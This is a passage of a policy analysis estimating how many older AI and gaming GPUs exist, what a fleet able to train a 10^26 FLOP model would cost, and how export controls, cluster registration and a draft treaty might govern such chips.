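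Pluralis had more volunteers than it could use. It allowed only about 60 contributors at a time, and two thirds of the 612 who tried to join never got in. Even if all 612 had each run an RTX 5090 at the same utilisation, they would have needed about a century to reach 10^26 FLOP. Pluralis hopes to attract more people by offering them a share of the model's value. Each machine holds only one stage, so no contributor can take the whole model and use it without the others.

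The 10^26 threshold is an easier target than the frontier because it is fixed. If internet runs kept growing 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B, one would cross it around the end of 2027. The 210-fold growth this requires is also well within Epoch AI's range. However, finishing such a run in 100 days would take a network several times faster than Folding@home at its peak. The only known internet run larger than GPT-3's training run used data-centre chips.

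## How many of these chips exist, and what a fleet would cost

A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 93,000 A100s, 470,000 V100s or 90,000 RTX 5090s, before allowing for failures. Nvidia does not publish sales by model, so estimates of how many chips exist come from its revenue, surveys of gamers and, for cards once used to mine cryptocurrency, the mining network's power use.

### A100s and A800s

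The best estimate of A100 sales comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which divides Nvidia's AI chip revenue by estimated prices and uses the company's comments to investors to work out which models it was selling. The quarterly estimates add up to about 896,000 A100s from the start of 2022 to the end of 2023, and their 90% ranges add up to between 690,000 and 1.16 million. Adding ranges usually exaggerates uncertainty, but an error in the price would shift every quarter in the same direction, and the price, which Epoch AI puts at $10,000 to $15,000 per chip, is a large source of uncertainty.

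Nvidia also sold about 121,000 A800s, the version it made for China when US rules restricted exports of the A100 in 2022. The A800 calculates as fast as the A100, but its NVLink connections run at 400 GB per second instead of 600. For the 0.91-trillion-parameter example model, tensor parallelism would add about 4% to the training time on A800s and 2% on A100s, so the two chips are nearly equivalent for training it. New rules ended A800 sales in October 2023.

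A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore take about a tenth of the A100s sold in those two years, or 13% at the lower speed estimated for GPT-4's chips. A 10^27 FLOP run of the same length would take 930,000 A100s, slightly more than the total sold.

These figures leave out the A100s that Nvidia shipped between June 2020 and the end of 2021. An older dataset from Epoch AI covers that period. Epoch used the mix of chips in known clusters, which account for about 20% of Nvidia's sales, and assumed that the other 80% had the same mix. This gives a total of 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s from chips of the A100's generation by the end of 2021, equal to about 700,000 A100s. But for 2022 and 2023, the older method gives about twice as many chips as the newer one. If it overstates earlier sales by as much, the number was closer to 350,000.

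Some of these chips have since failed. The older dataset assumes that a chip lasts five years on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. If so, about two thirds of the A100s sold in 2022 and 2023 would still work at the end of 2026. Including A100s sold earlier, roughly 750,000 to 870,000 would still work. The assumption may be too pessimistic, because it is based partly on recorded failures that did not always destroy the chip.

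### V100s

The only estimate for V100s, from the same older dataset, peaks at 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 2021, or about 880,000 chips. If the method overstates V100s as much as it seems to overstate A100s, Nvidia sold about 440,000, fewer than the 470,000 needed for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP.

Age makes the shortage worse. Nvidia sold most of its V100s between 2018 and 2020, so a five-year average lifespan would leave only about 100,000 working at the end of 2026, even starting from the higher figure. There are therefore probably too few V100s for a 100-day run. A slower run, using 64,000 V100s for almost three years, would need most of those still working.

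### RTX 3090s, 4090s and 5090s

The best evidence of how many gaming cards exist is the monthly hardware survey by Steam, the largest online shop for PC games. In early 2026, 0.41% of the computers surveyed had an RTX 3090 and 0.76% had an RTX 4090. The RTX 5090's share rose from 0.19% in June 2025 to 0.60% in December 2025, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5070 Is Now More Popular Than RTX 4070*.

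To turn these shares into numbers of cards, we need the number of Steam users. 3DTested (2026) reports that more than 36 million people use Steam at the same time, which gives a minimum. Several times as many use it over a month, and we assume four times as many for the upper figures in the table.

| Chip | Estimated number | Needed for 10^26 FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 900,000 sold in 2022–23, plus 350,000–700,000 earlier | 93,000 |
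| A800 | 121,000 sold | 93,000 |
| V100 | 440,000–880,000 sold | 470,000 |
| RTX 3090 | 150,000–590,000 in gaming PCs | 408,000 |
| RTX 4090 | 270,000–1.1 million in gaming PCs | 175,000 |
| RTX 5090 | 220,000–860,000 in gaming PCs | 90,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 4.3 million sold | 29,000 |

The gaming figures are rough. Digital Trends points out that the survey is voluntary, and its results sometimes jump implausibly. The RTX 5070, a cheaper card, apparently gained 6.55 percentage points in February 2026. The survey also misses cards in servers and workstations, where much of the AI work on gaming cards happens.

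Sales figures give a rough idea of how many consumer cards exist. Nvidia had shipped about 130,000 RTX 4090s within weeks of the card's launch in late 2022, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 sales hit 130,000*, so a total of several hundred thousand to a million is plausible. The market research firm Jon Peddie Research counted 26.3 million desktop graphics cards of all models sold in the first three quarters of 2024, according to TechPowerUp, and 9.2 million in the first quarter of 2025, according to Sims's *Nvidia reaches historic 92% GPU market share*. A fleet of 90,000 RTX 5090s would equal about 1% of one quarter's desktop card sales, but a much larger share of RTX 5090 sales.

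### The graphics cards that mined Ethereum

Until September 2022, the largest network of graphics cards mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum. *Ethereum Emissions* (McDonald, 2021), later updated with data to the end of mining, estimates that the network's power use peaked at 3.3 gigawatts in May 2022, with a range of 2.3 to 4.6. The median card drew 109 watts, or about 145 including the rest of the computer, cooling and losses in the grid, so 3.3 gigawatts would have powered a little over 20 million cards.

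If each card did just 5 TFLOP/s of useful work, 20 million of them would reach 10^26 FLOP in under two weeks. But most were badly suited to training. Figures from a popular mining program suggest that in November 2021 about a quarter of the cards were Nvidia RTX 3070s or AMD Radeon RX 580s with 8 GB of memory, which is too little to train even one layer of a 0.29-trillion-parameter model. Miners also often connected each card through a single PCIe lane, at about 1 GB per second, because mining sends almost no data.

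Ownership was also widely spread. At one mining pool that McDonald studied, about three quarters of the mining speed came from computers with roughly six cards each. But some companies had large fleets. Hut 8, a Canadian miner, spent $30 million in 2021 on what McDonald estimates were 20,000 to 60,000 cards.

Ethereum stopped using miners on September 15, 2022. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023) tracked where their computing power went by measuring total mining speed on other cryptocurrencies that graphics cards can mine. At least 41% of it moved to those currencies at first. Within six months, mining paid about an eighth as much as before, and the share had fallen to about 12%, or roughly 2 million cards. The large miners Hut 8 and HIVE turned their cards to AI and scientific computing, but both reported major losses.

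There is no public count of where the rest went. Many probably went to gamers through second-hand sales, and the older ones have little value for AI. The fleet's history is more useful as evidence about incentives, since payments attracted about 20 million cards and most left once the payments fell.

### How many could work together

A100s are spread across many sites. OpenAI's cluster for GPT-4, Meta's two research clusters and DeepSeek's Fire-Flyer 2 had about 59,000 in total, fewer than a 100-day run would need, and they belonged to companies in two countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that private companies have built up AI clusters faster than governments and universities have, so a government that wanted a fleet of this size would probably have to rent or requisition it.

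Most surviving A100s also seem to be in use. In August 2026 they still rented for $1.79 an hour on the public site that Luo and colleagues used, more than twice the bulk price of $0.80 that Clark assumed in 2024. The two prices are not fully comparable, because Clark's includes a discount for large customers, but A100s would not rent for $1.79 if there were no demand for them. An owner who used 93,000 of them for 100 days would give up about $400 million in rent at the 2026 price.

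Taking the A100s and A800s in the sales estimate out of service would hardly affect the world's supply of computing power, because they make up only about 2% of the total sold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts that total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents by early 2026.

### The grey market

Buyers could also build a fleet through the grey market, but the smuggling cases made public in 2026 mainly involved newer or unspecified chips. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that in August, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, over the illegal sale of 130 B300 servers to Chinese customers. The B300 is a recent Nvidia chip, about two and a half times as fast as an H100. If each server had eight chips, the shipment had the computing power of about 2,600 H100s. At 40% utilisation,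 it could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in under four months, or one of 10^26 in about three years.

Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* covers a larger American case from October, in which a California company owner was arrested and accused of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers with Nvidia parts. The article does not name the chips. Epoch AI has found prices of about $35,000 per chip for H100 servers and up to $55,000 for the newest systems, so the shipments may have contained 5,000 to 9,000 chips. A single buyer who received them all and could connect them could reach 10^26 FLOP in seven months to a year.

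The December EconoTimes article *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes an inspection involving 2,107 servers, or almost 17,000 chips at eight per server. These are allegations, and prosecutions probably cover only part of the trade. There seems to be no public count of smuggled A100s. Workshops in China have also rebuilt RTX 4090s for servers, with slimmer coolers and extra memory, but there are no reliable numbers for those either.

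Smugglers and their customers have good reason to prefer new chips, because each shipment carries a risk and new chips fit more computing power into each crate. The A100 fleet would fill about 11,600 servers, while B300s with the same total speed would fill about 1,450.

Legal second-hand sales are equally hard to measure. Epoch AI finds that A100s and H100s sold for about half their original price two years after release, and assumes that prices fall by 30% a year. At that rate, an A100 bought for $12,000 in late 2022 would now be worth about $3,000, and a fleet of 93,000 about $280 million. The real resale price must be well above $3,000, because an owner could take in that much in ten weeks by renting the chip out at $1.79 an hour. Even after paying for servers and electricity, renting would be more profitable than selling at that price.

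### Correcting Clark's estimate

Clark estimated that renting enough chips for 10^26 FLOP would cost $119 million with A100s and $69 million with H100s. At 40% utilisation instead of the 60% Clark assumed, the A100 run would take 223 million chip-hours. That would cost $178 million at Clark's price of $0.80 per chip-hour, or about $400 million at the 2026 price of $1.79.

Hardware failures would raise the cost further. If failures occurred at the rate Meta recorded for Llama 3 and each restart took ten minutes, the 100-day run would take 163 days and cost about $650 million, more than five times Clark's original figure.

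Clark's $69 million cost estimate for H100s assumed 8-bit arithmetic and a rental price of $2 an hour. The H200, which calculates at the same speed, rented for $4 an hour in August 2026. At that price, the estimate rises to $139 million with 8-bit arithmetic, or $280 million with 16-bit.

### Four fleets compared

The table compares the costs of a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP. It uses Epoch AI's average prices for new chips, $12,000 for an A100 and $25,000 for an H100. The RTX 5090 is at its launch price of $1,999, and the $500 price for a V100 is an assumption. Data centres draw about twice the rated power of their chips, according to Epoch AI, so the electricity column uses double the chips' rated power, at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour.

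| Fleet | Price of the chips | Rent for the run | Chip power | Electricity for the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93,000 A100s | $1.1 billion | $400 million | 37 MW | $18 million |
| 470,000 V100s | $240 million | unknown | 141 MW | $68 million |
| 90,000 RTX 5090s | $180 million | $67 million | 52 MW | $25 million |
| 29,000 H100s | $730 million | $280 million | 20 MW | $10 million |

Much of the apparent price advantage of gaming cards comes from what the prices leave out. The $67 million estimate for gaming cards uses Luo and colleagues' own cost of $0.31 an hour, which includes no profit. On the same five-year basis, an H100 server at $35,000 per chip would cost about $0.94 per chip-hour, so the H100 run would cost about $66 million. An A100 server at its 2020 list price of $25,000 per chip would bring the A100 run to about $145 million.

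A complete fleet would cost a similar amount with RTX 5090s or H100s. Luo and colleagues' figures imply about $1.2 billion for 11,250 gaming servers, including five years of electricity. The H100 servers would cost about $1.0 billion without electricity. Neither figure covers a data centre or the large network that would connect the servers. A memory shortage has raised graphics card prices since the RTX 5090's launch, according to Club386's *Steam Hardware Survey shows 16GB VRAM GPUs and eight-core CPUs* (2026).

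The V100 fleet is cheap to buy but expensive to run. Doubling the chip power may overstate the fleet's power needs a little. According to DV Hardware, a workstation with four V100s draws up to 1,500 watts, or 375 per chip, which comes to 176 megawatts for the whole fleet before cooling. But if failures stretched the run to two years, the electricity could cost nearly $500 million. The smaller fleet of 64,000 V100s would use about $100 million of electricity over its three-year run.

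For a 10^27 FLOP run, the figures in the table would be at least ten times as large. The run would take about 7% of all H100s sold.

### Who could assemble each fleet

A large cloud company could most easily assemble 93,000 A100s, since it might already own many and could afford the rest, but it would have little reason to because it would also own faster chips. It could also build the RTX 5090 fleet if it ignored Nvidia's licence, but H100s would cost about the same and be far less trouble.

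China's government could probably gather enough A800s. About 100,000 of the 121,000 would still work at the end of 2026 under Epoch AI's lifespan assumption, and Chinese companies also bought A100s before the 2022 restrictions. The government would have to take the chips from many owners and move them to a few sites. But China has better options. Nvidia sold it about 116,000 H800s, a version of the H100, before the October 2023 ban. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei sold about 1.25 million of its own AI chips in 2024 and 2025, with the combined 8-bit speed of about 700,000 H100s. A country without such supplies could buy used A100s, but collecting 93,000 might take years and would be hard to hide from sellers.

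A smuggling network could more plausibly supply a few thousand new chips for a 10^26 FLOP run than tens of thousands of old ones. RTX 5090s are easier to buy in small lots because shops sell them to anyone, but the buyer would still need 11,250 servers, a fast network and about 100 megawatts of power.

Gamers already own enough RTX 5090s for a year-long run over the internet. The run would need 63,000 cards, between 7% and 29% of the estimated number in gaming PCs, and every card would have to run day and night. The electricity would cost each owner at least $500 a year. Few people would pay that for someone else's model, so the organiser would have to pay them, as Ethereum paid its miners.

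## What the answer means for governing AI chips

Laws such as SB 53 cover a training run whatever chips it uses, but they rely on the developer to report it. Rules about chips give governments a way to check those reports. Most proposals for such rules focus on new data-centre chips, although enough A100s and RTX 5090s already exist for a 10^26 FLOP run. How much this gap matters depends on how long these chips last, how easy a large fleet is to detect, and how quickly better methods reduce the compute a developer needs.

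### Which chips need an export licence

The US Commerce Department decides which chips need an export licence mainly by their total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = dense peak speed in TFLOP/s × bits per number

A chip's TPP score uses whichever number format gives the highest result. An A100 performs 312 TFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,992. For the RTX 4090, Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* gives 5,280, based on 660 TFLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. Gaming cards run at half that speed in training, so TPP overrates them compared with data-centre chips.

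| Chip | TPP | Licence needed to export to China |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2,000 | probably not |
| RTX 3090 | 2,272 | probably not |
| A100 | 4,992 | yes |
| RTX 4090 | 5,280 | yes |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | yes |

The export-control limit, a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, dates from October 2023, when the US Commerce Department simplified its definition of a controlled chip (Federal Register, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). In a filing to investors that month, Nvidia (2023) listed the A100, A800 and RTX 4090 among the chips that would need a licence for China and several other countries, including Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. The list doesn't include the V100, but Nvidia notes that it is incomplete. The rule also has a second test, based on performance per unit of chip area, so a chip with a low TPP can still be controlled.

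The TPP limit applies to each chip and does not cap how many compliant chips a Chinese company may buy. For example, Nvidia made a slower version of the RTX 4090, the RTX 4090D, which has a TPP score just under 4,800 and could be sold in China, according to PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China (updated)*.

In January 2026 the department relaxed its policy for some controlled chips. It now reviews applications to export a chip to China case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB per second (Federal Register, 2026). An A100 is far below both limits. Under guidance from May, legitimate data-centre operators can also keep using chips they already have, at least until further notice, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

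### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies can avoid importing chips by renting them in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19 is meant to close this route (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)). Exporters now need a licence if they know that controlled chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)).

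That is the combined score of about 760 H100s, 2,400 A100s or 1,800 RTX 5090s. At 40% utilisation, 2,400 A100s would take about 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The limit therefore covers any Chinese customer renting A100s for a 10^26 run in one data centre or several linked ones.

The rule also covers some chips that Nvidia sold years ago. An operator that bought A100s for another purpose needs a licence before it starts renting them to Chinese companies above the limit. Operators that were already doing so have until mid-February 2027 to get one. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the department's claims about these earlier arrangements are open to challenge.

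Export controls have two larger gaps. They do not apply to an American developer that trains on its own chips in the United States, and they cannot recall the A100s and A800s already in China.

### Rules for clusters

Until President Trump revoked it, Executive Order 14110 required companies, including American ones, to report any cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second and network links above 100 Gbit/s. In 16-bit arithmetic, that compute threshold equals about 101,000 H100s, 320,000 A100s or 800,000 V100s. The order also counted integer operations, so 160,000 A100s would have reached the threshold using 8-bit integers.

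The 93,000 A100s needed for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would have been below the reporting threshold for clusters either way. Their owner would still have had to report the training run, but the government could not have relied on the cluster register to detect an unreported run.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, has proposed much stricter limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval above 10^22. Under those limits, Puro-2B, the small model trained on 96 gaming cards, would have needed approval, and training GPT-4 would have been illegal.

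Under the draft, governments would have to register and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (253,184 TPP in total). The draft also sets a memory limit of 1,280 GB. The table shows the smallest number of each chip that would cross each limit. It also shows how many would cross the computing limit if the rule counted only 16-bit speed with 32-bit sums, which is a fairer measure for gaming cards.

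| Chip | By TPP | By 16-bit speed | By memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 80 GB | 51 | 51 | 17 |
| V100, 32 GB | 127 | 127 | 41 |
| RTX 3090 | 112 | 223 | 54 |
| RTX 4090 | 48 | 96 | 54 |
| RTX 5090 | 38 | 76 | 41 |

Scher and colleagues chose the level so that an unregistered cluster could not reach the banned amount of training in a reasonable time. They estimate that 16 H100s working in 8-bit at 50% utilisation would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Fifty A100s would take about four years to reach 10^24, because they lack the faster 8-bit format. Either cluster would take centuries to reach 10^26 FLOP.

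### Location checks and chips already sold

Governments could also require a way to verify where chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require controlled chips to have a location-checking mechanism before export. In one common design, a trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so if the round trip over fibre takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server.

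Such checks are easiest to build into new chips. Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop on-chip controls that could withstand a capable government that is worried about being caught. They think engineers could retrofit older chips within another year or two, but only if governments already knew where those chips were.

Nvidia could add weaker tracking to chips already in use through a firmware update, but owners could decline to install it. The draft treaty would combine the tracking with security patches that owners want. That would work better for A100s than for V100s, because Nvidia plans to end driver support for V100s in 2028, after which their owners would have few updates to lose by refusing.

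Most other measures for existing chips leave the hardware unchanged. Governments can require owners to declare large clusters, compare the declarations with sales records from Nvidia and server makers, and send inspectors. They can also pay owners to move chips into monitored buildings.

### Why old chips may not matter much

A100s and A800s make up only about 2% of the computing power of all AI chips sold. If that total doubled every year, their share would fall to about 0.25% by early 2029, even if none of them broke. But many will break. If chips last five years on average, as Epoch AI assumed in its older dataset, fewer than 93,000 A100s will still be working by the end of 2029.

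Large fleets are also hard to hide. At equal utilisation, V100s draw about 3.4 times as much power as the H100s that could do the same work, and at the speed V100s reached in training GPT-3, they would draw about seven times as much. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find any data centre with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, or 32,000 A100s.

Spreading the chips over several sites would make each site smaller, but the owner would still need a lot of money and fast links between the sites. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz said that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even across several sites. Governments could track those companies' purchases and ask cloud providers for information about large customers. Laying fibre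 between sites also requires visible construction work.

Ordinary internet connections cannot replace that fibre in standard training. Even a 10 Gbit/s business connection is far too slow, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*.

The same article estimates that training Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the most of any known training run at the time. There seems to be no public estimate of a larger run in 2026. Matching Grok 4 in 100 days would take about 465,000 A100s, more than half of those still working. Old chips are therefore already nearly irrelevant if only the very largest models are dangerous.

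### Why they may matter more

The risk from old chips depends on how many there are, not on their share of the total. Scher and colleagues make this point in response to the argument that new chips will soon outnumber old ones. A fleet of 93,000 A100s can do the same work whether it makes up 2% or 0.2% of the world's computing power.

The largest training runs are also a poor guide to how much compute a capable model needs, since some of Anthropic's frontier models in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

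Chips may also outlast the five-year estimate. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes independent repair shops in China that salvage parts from dead boards of banned GPUs. Such repairs could keep some A100s working longer, although nobody seems to have counted them.

Low-communication training weakens the argument that a large fleet needs special links. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that such methods often cut communication between replicas by a factor of up to 500, and warns that this makes it harder for governments to detect a run or shut it down. Reinforcement learning needs even less communication, so *Transformer* describes the optimistic view as true only for now. Simulations in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) showed that dispersed training could pass existing legal thresholds,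 but at high cost.

None of these methods reduces the number of operations a run needs, so Kryś and colleagues expect large companies to keep their lead and export controls to stay useful. Better algorithms are a more serious problem for hardware rules because they reduce the number of operations needed for a given ability.

### What a threefold yearly gain would do

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After t years, a developer would need:

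compute = 10^26 / 3^t

The table applies this formula to a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train at the end of 2026. It compares the A100s needed for a 100-day run at 40% utilisation with the number still working if chips last five years on average.

| End of year | Compute for the same ability | A100s needed | A100s still working | Number of such fleets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10^26 FLOP | 93,000 | 750,000–870,000 | 8–9 |
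| 2027 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 31,000 | 470,000 | 15 |
| 2028 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10,300 | 220,000 | 21 |
| 2029 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 3,400 | 75,000 | 22 |

At this rate, the number of A100s needed falls faster than the chips wear out. By the end of 2029, more than nine tenths of today's working A100s would be gone, but the rest could form more than twice as many fleets as today. Each fleet could train a model as good as a 10^26 FLOP model from 2026, which by then would be far behind the frontier. The calculation therefore matters most for dangers that depend on a fixed level of ability, such as help with making a biological weapon, and less for competition between developers.

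Three years of ageing cuts the number of working A100s about elevenfold, so the number of possible fleets grows only if the yearly gain is more than about 2.2-fold. The threefold figure comes from an analysis by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), which gives a range of about 1.8-fold to fivefold. At 1.8-fold, a run would still need about 16,000 A100s at the end of 2029, and the A100s still working could form only about five fleets.

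There are other reasons to doubt that developers on old chips would gain threefold a year. The analysis measured how well models predict text, which is only a rough guide to what they can do. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone accounted for a 7.2-fold gain, nearly two years of average progress. Some improvements work best in very large models, and others depend on features that old chips lack, such as 8-bit arithmetic or very fast links. Leading companies also keep many of their best methods secret.

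Progress could also be faster than the average. Scher and colleagues worry most about sudden jumps, because governments would get little warning that their limits had become too high. If the threefold rate continued, the registration level would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to about 5 after one year and 2 after two years to give the same protection. Two H100-equivalents is about six A100s or, by TPP, five RTX 5090s. The treaty would therefore restrict research into better algorithms as well as hardware. Restricting research is much more intrusive than registering chips, but a government that rejected it would have to accept that any fixed hardware limit becomes weaker over time.

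### Comparing the remedies

Waiting for old chips to wear out costs nothing, but it leaves the risk in place for at least three years. Waiting is reasonable for V100s, since probably only about 100,000 still work and each one is slow. It is a weaker policy for A100s if algorithms improve quickly, and it does not work for gaming cards because Nvidia keeps selling new ones.

Registering existing clusters would do more. The smallest A100 fleet that could reach 10^26 FLOP in a year has about 25,000 chips, or 7,900 H100-equivalents. A registration threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents would cover such a fleet by a wide margin if it were at a single site, and would affect few owners other than large companies, governments and research centres. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, that margin would last a little under two years.

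The draft treaty sets a much lower level, but Scher and colleagues outline a way to reach it in stages. Authorities would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. Registering clusters of 16 to 100 would take up to two years. Because most AI chips are in large data centres, the early stages would cover most of the world's computing power. Finding the rest would take much more work per chip.

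Counting memory as well as speed would make the rules fit old chips better. An A100 has the same 80 GB of memory as an H100 but a third of its speed, so a rule based on speed alone allows three times as many A100s as H100s without registration. The draft's memory limit removes that difference. It is meant to make it harder for developers to avoid registration by splitting a run among many small clusters. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls should also consider memory bandwidth and the links inside a server. The January 2026 rule already uses memory bandwidth.

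Buying the chips back would be the most certain remedy, but only for the chips the government managed to buy. Buying every working V100 would cost about $50 million at $500 each. The remaining A100s would cost $2 billion to $10 billion, depending on whether they sell for $3,000 each or close to their original price. Most A100 owners are still earning money from their chips, so paying them to accept monitoring would probably be cheaper. The draft treaty allows both, and would also have governments buy broken chips so that nobody could repair them for secret use.

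A government buyback of gaming cards makes little sense while shops still sell them. People who own these cards mostly want them for games, and anyone planning a large training run could buy new ones to replace those the government removed.

For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, registering large clusters of any chip type seems the best value. It would cover the A100 fleets most likely to matter and give governments the information they would need for later inspections, retrofits or purchases. It would not detect a run spread over thousands of small owners, but no such run has come close to 10^26 FLOP.

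### The burden on ordinary owners

Stricter rules would affect people with no interest in training large models. Scher and colleagues argue that their limit would spare hobbyists, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. But 41 RTX 5090s, enough to cross the memory limit, cost about $82,000 at their launch price. The draft treats chips in the same place as a cluster even if nobody has connected them for AI work, and it counts hardware that owners could repurpose for AI. An internet café with 48 RTX 4090s, a small animation studio or a university laboratory might therefore have to register.

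The draft would also require governments to give 14 days' notice before anyone moves or sells an AI chip, a term that includes GPUs. It does not explicitly exempt used gaming cards, although its notes make clear that the aim is not to register every sale. A workable law would need to exempt them explicitly.

Export controls already cause gamers some inconvenience. In August 2026 a customer of Micro Center, an American computer shop, reported having to sign a form promising not to take an RTX 5090 out of the country before buying a ready-made PC with the card in it (TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form* (2026)). TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026) reports that the shop's paperwork follows federal advice on preventing smuggling, but that federal law does not appear to require the form.

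Requiring every buyer to fill out a form collects personal details from thousands of gamers but provides only weak evidence about who is building a fleet of GPUs. The draft treaty would have governments monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, which by TPP means three or more RTX 5090s. This threshold would exclude almost all gamers but still flag anyone who tried to buy thousands of cards in bulk.
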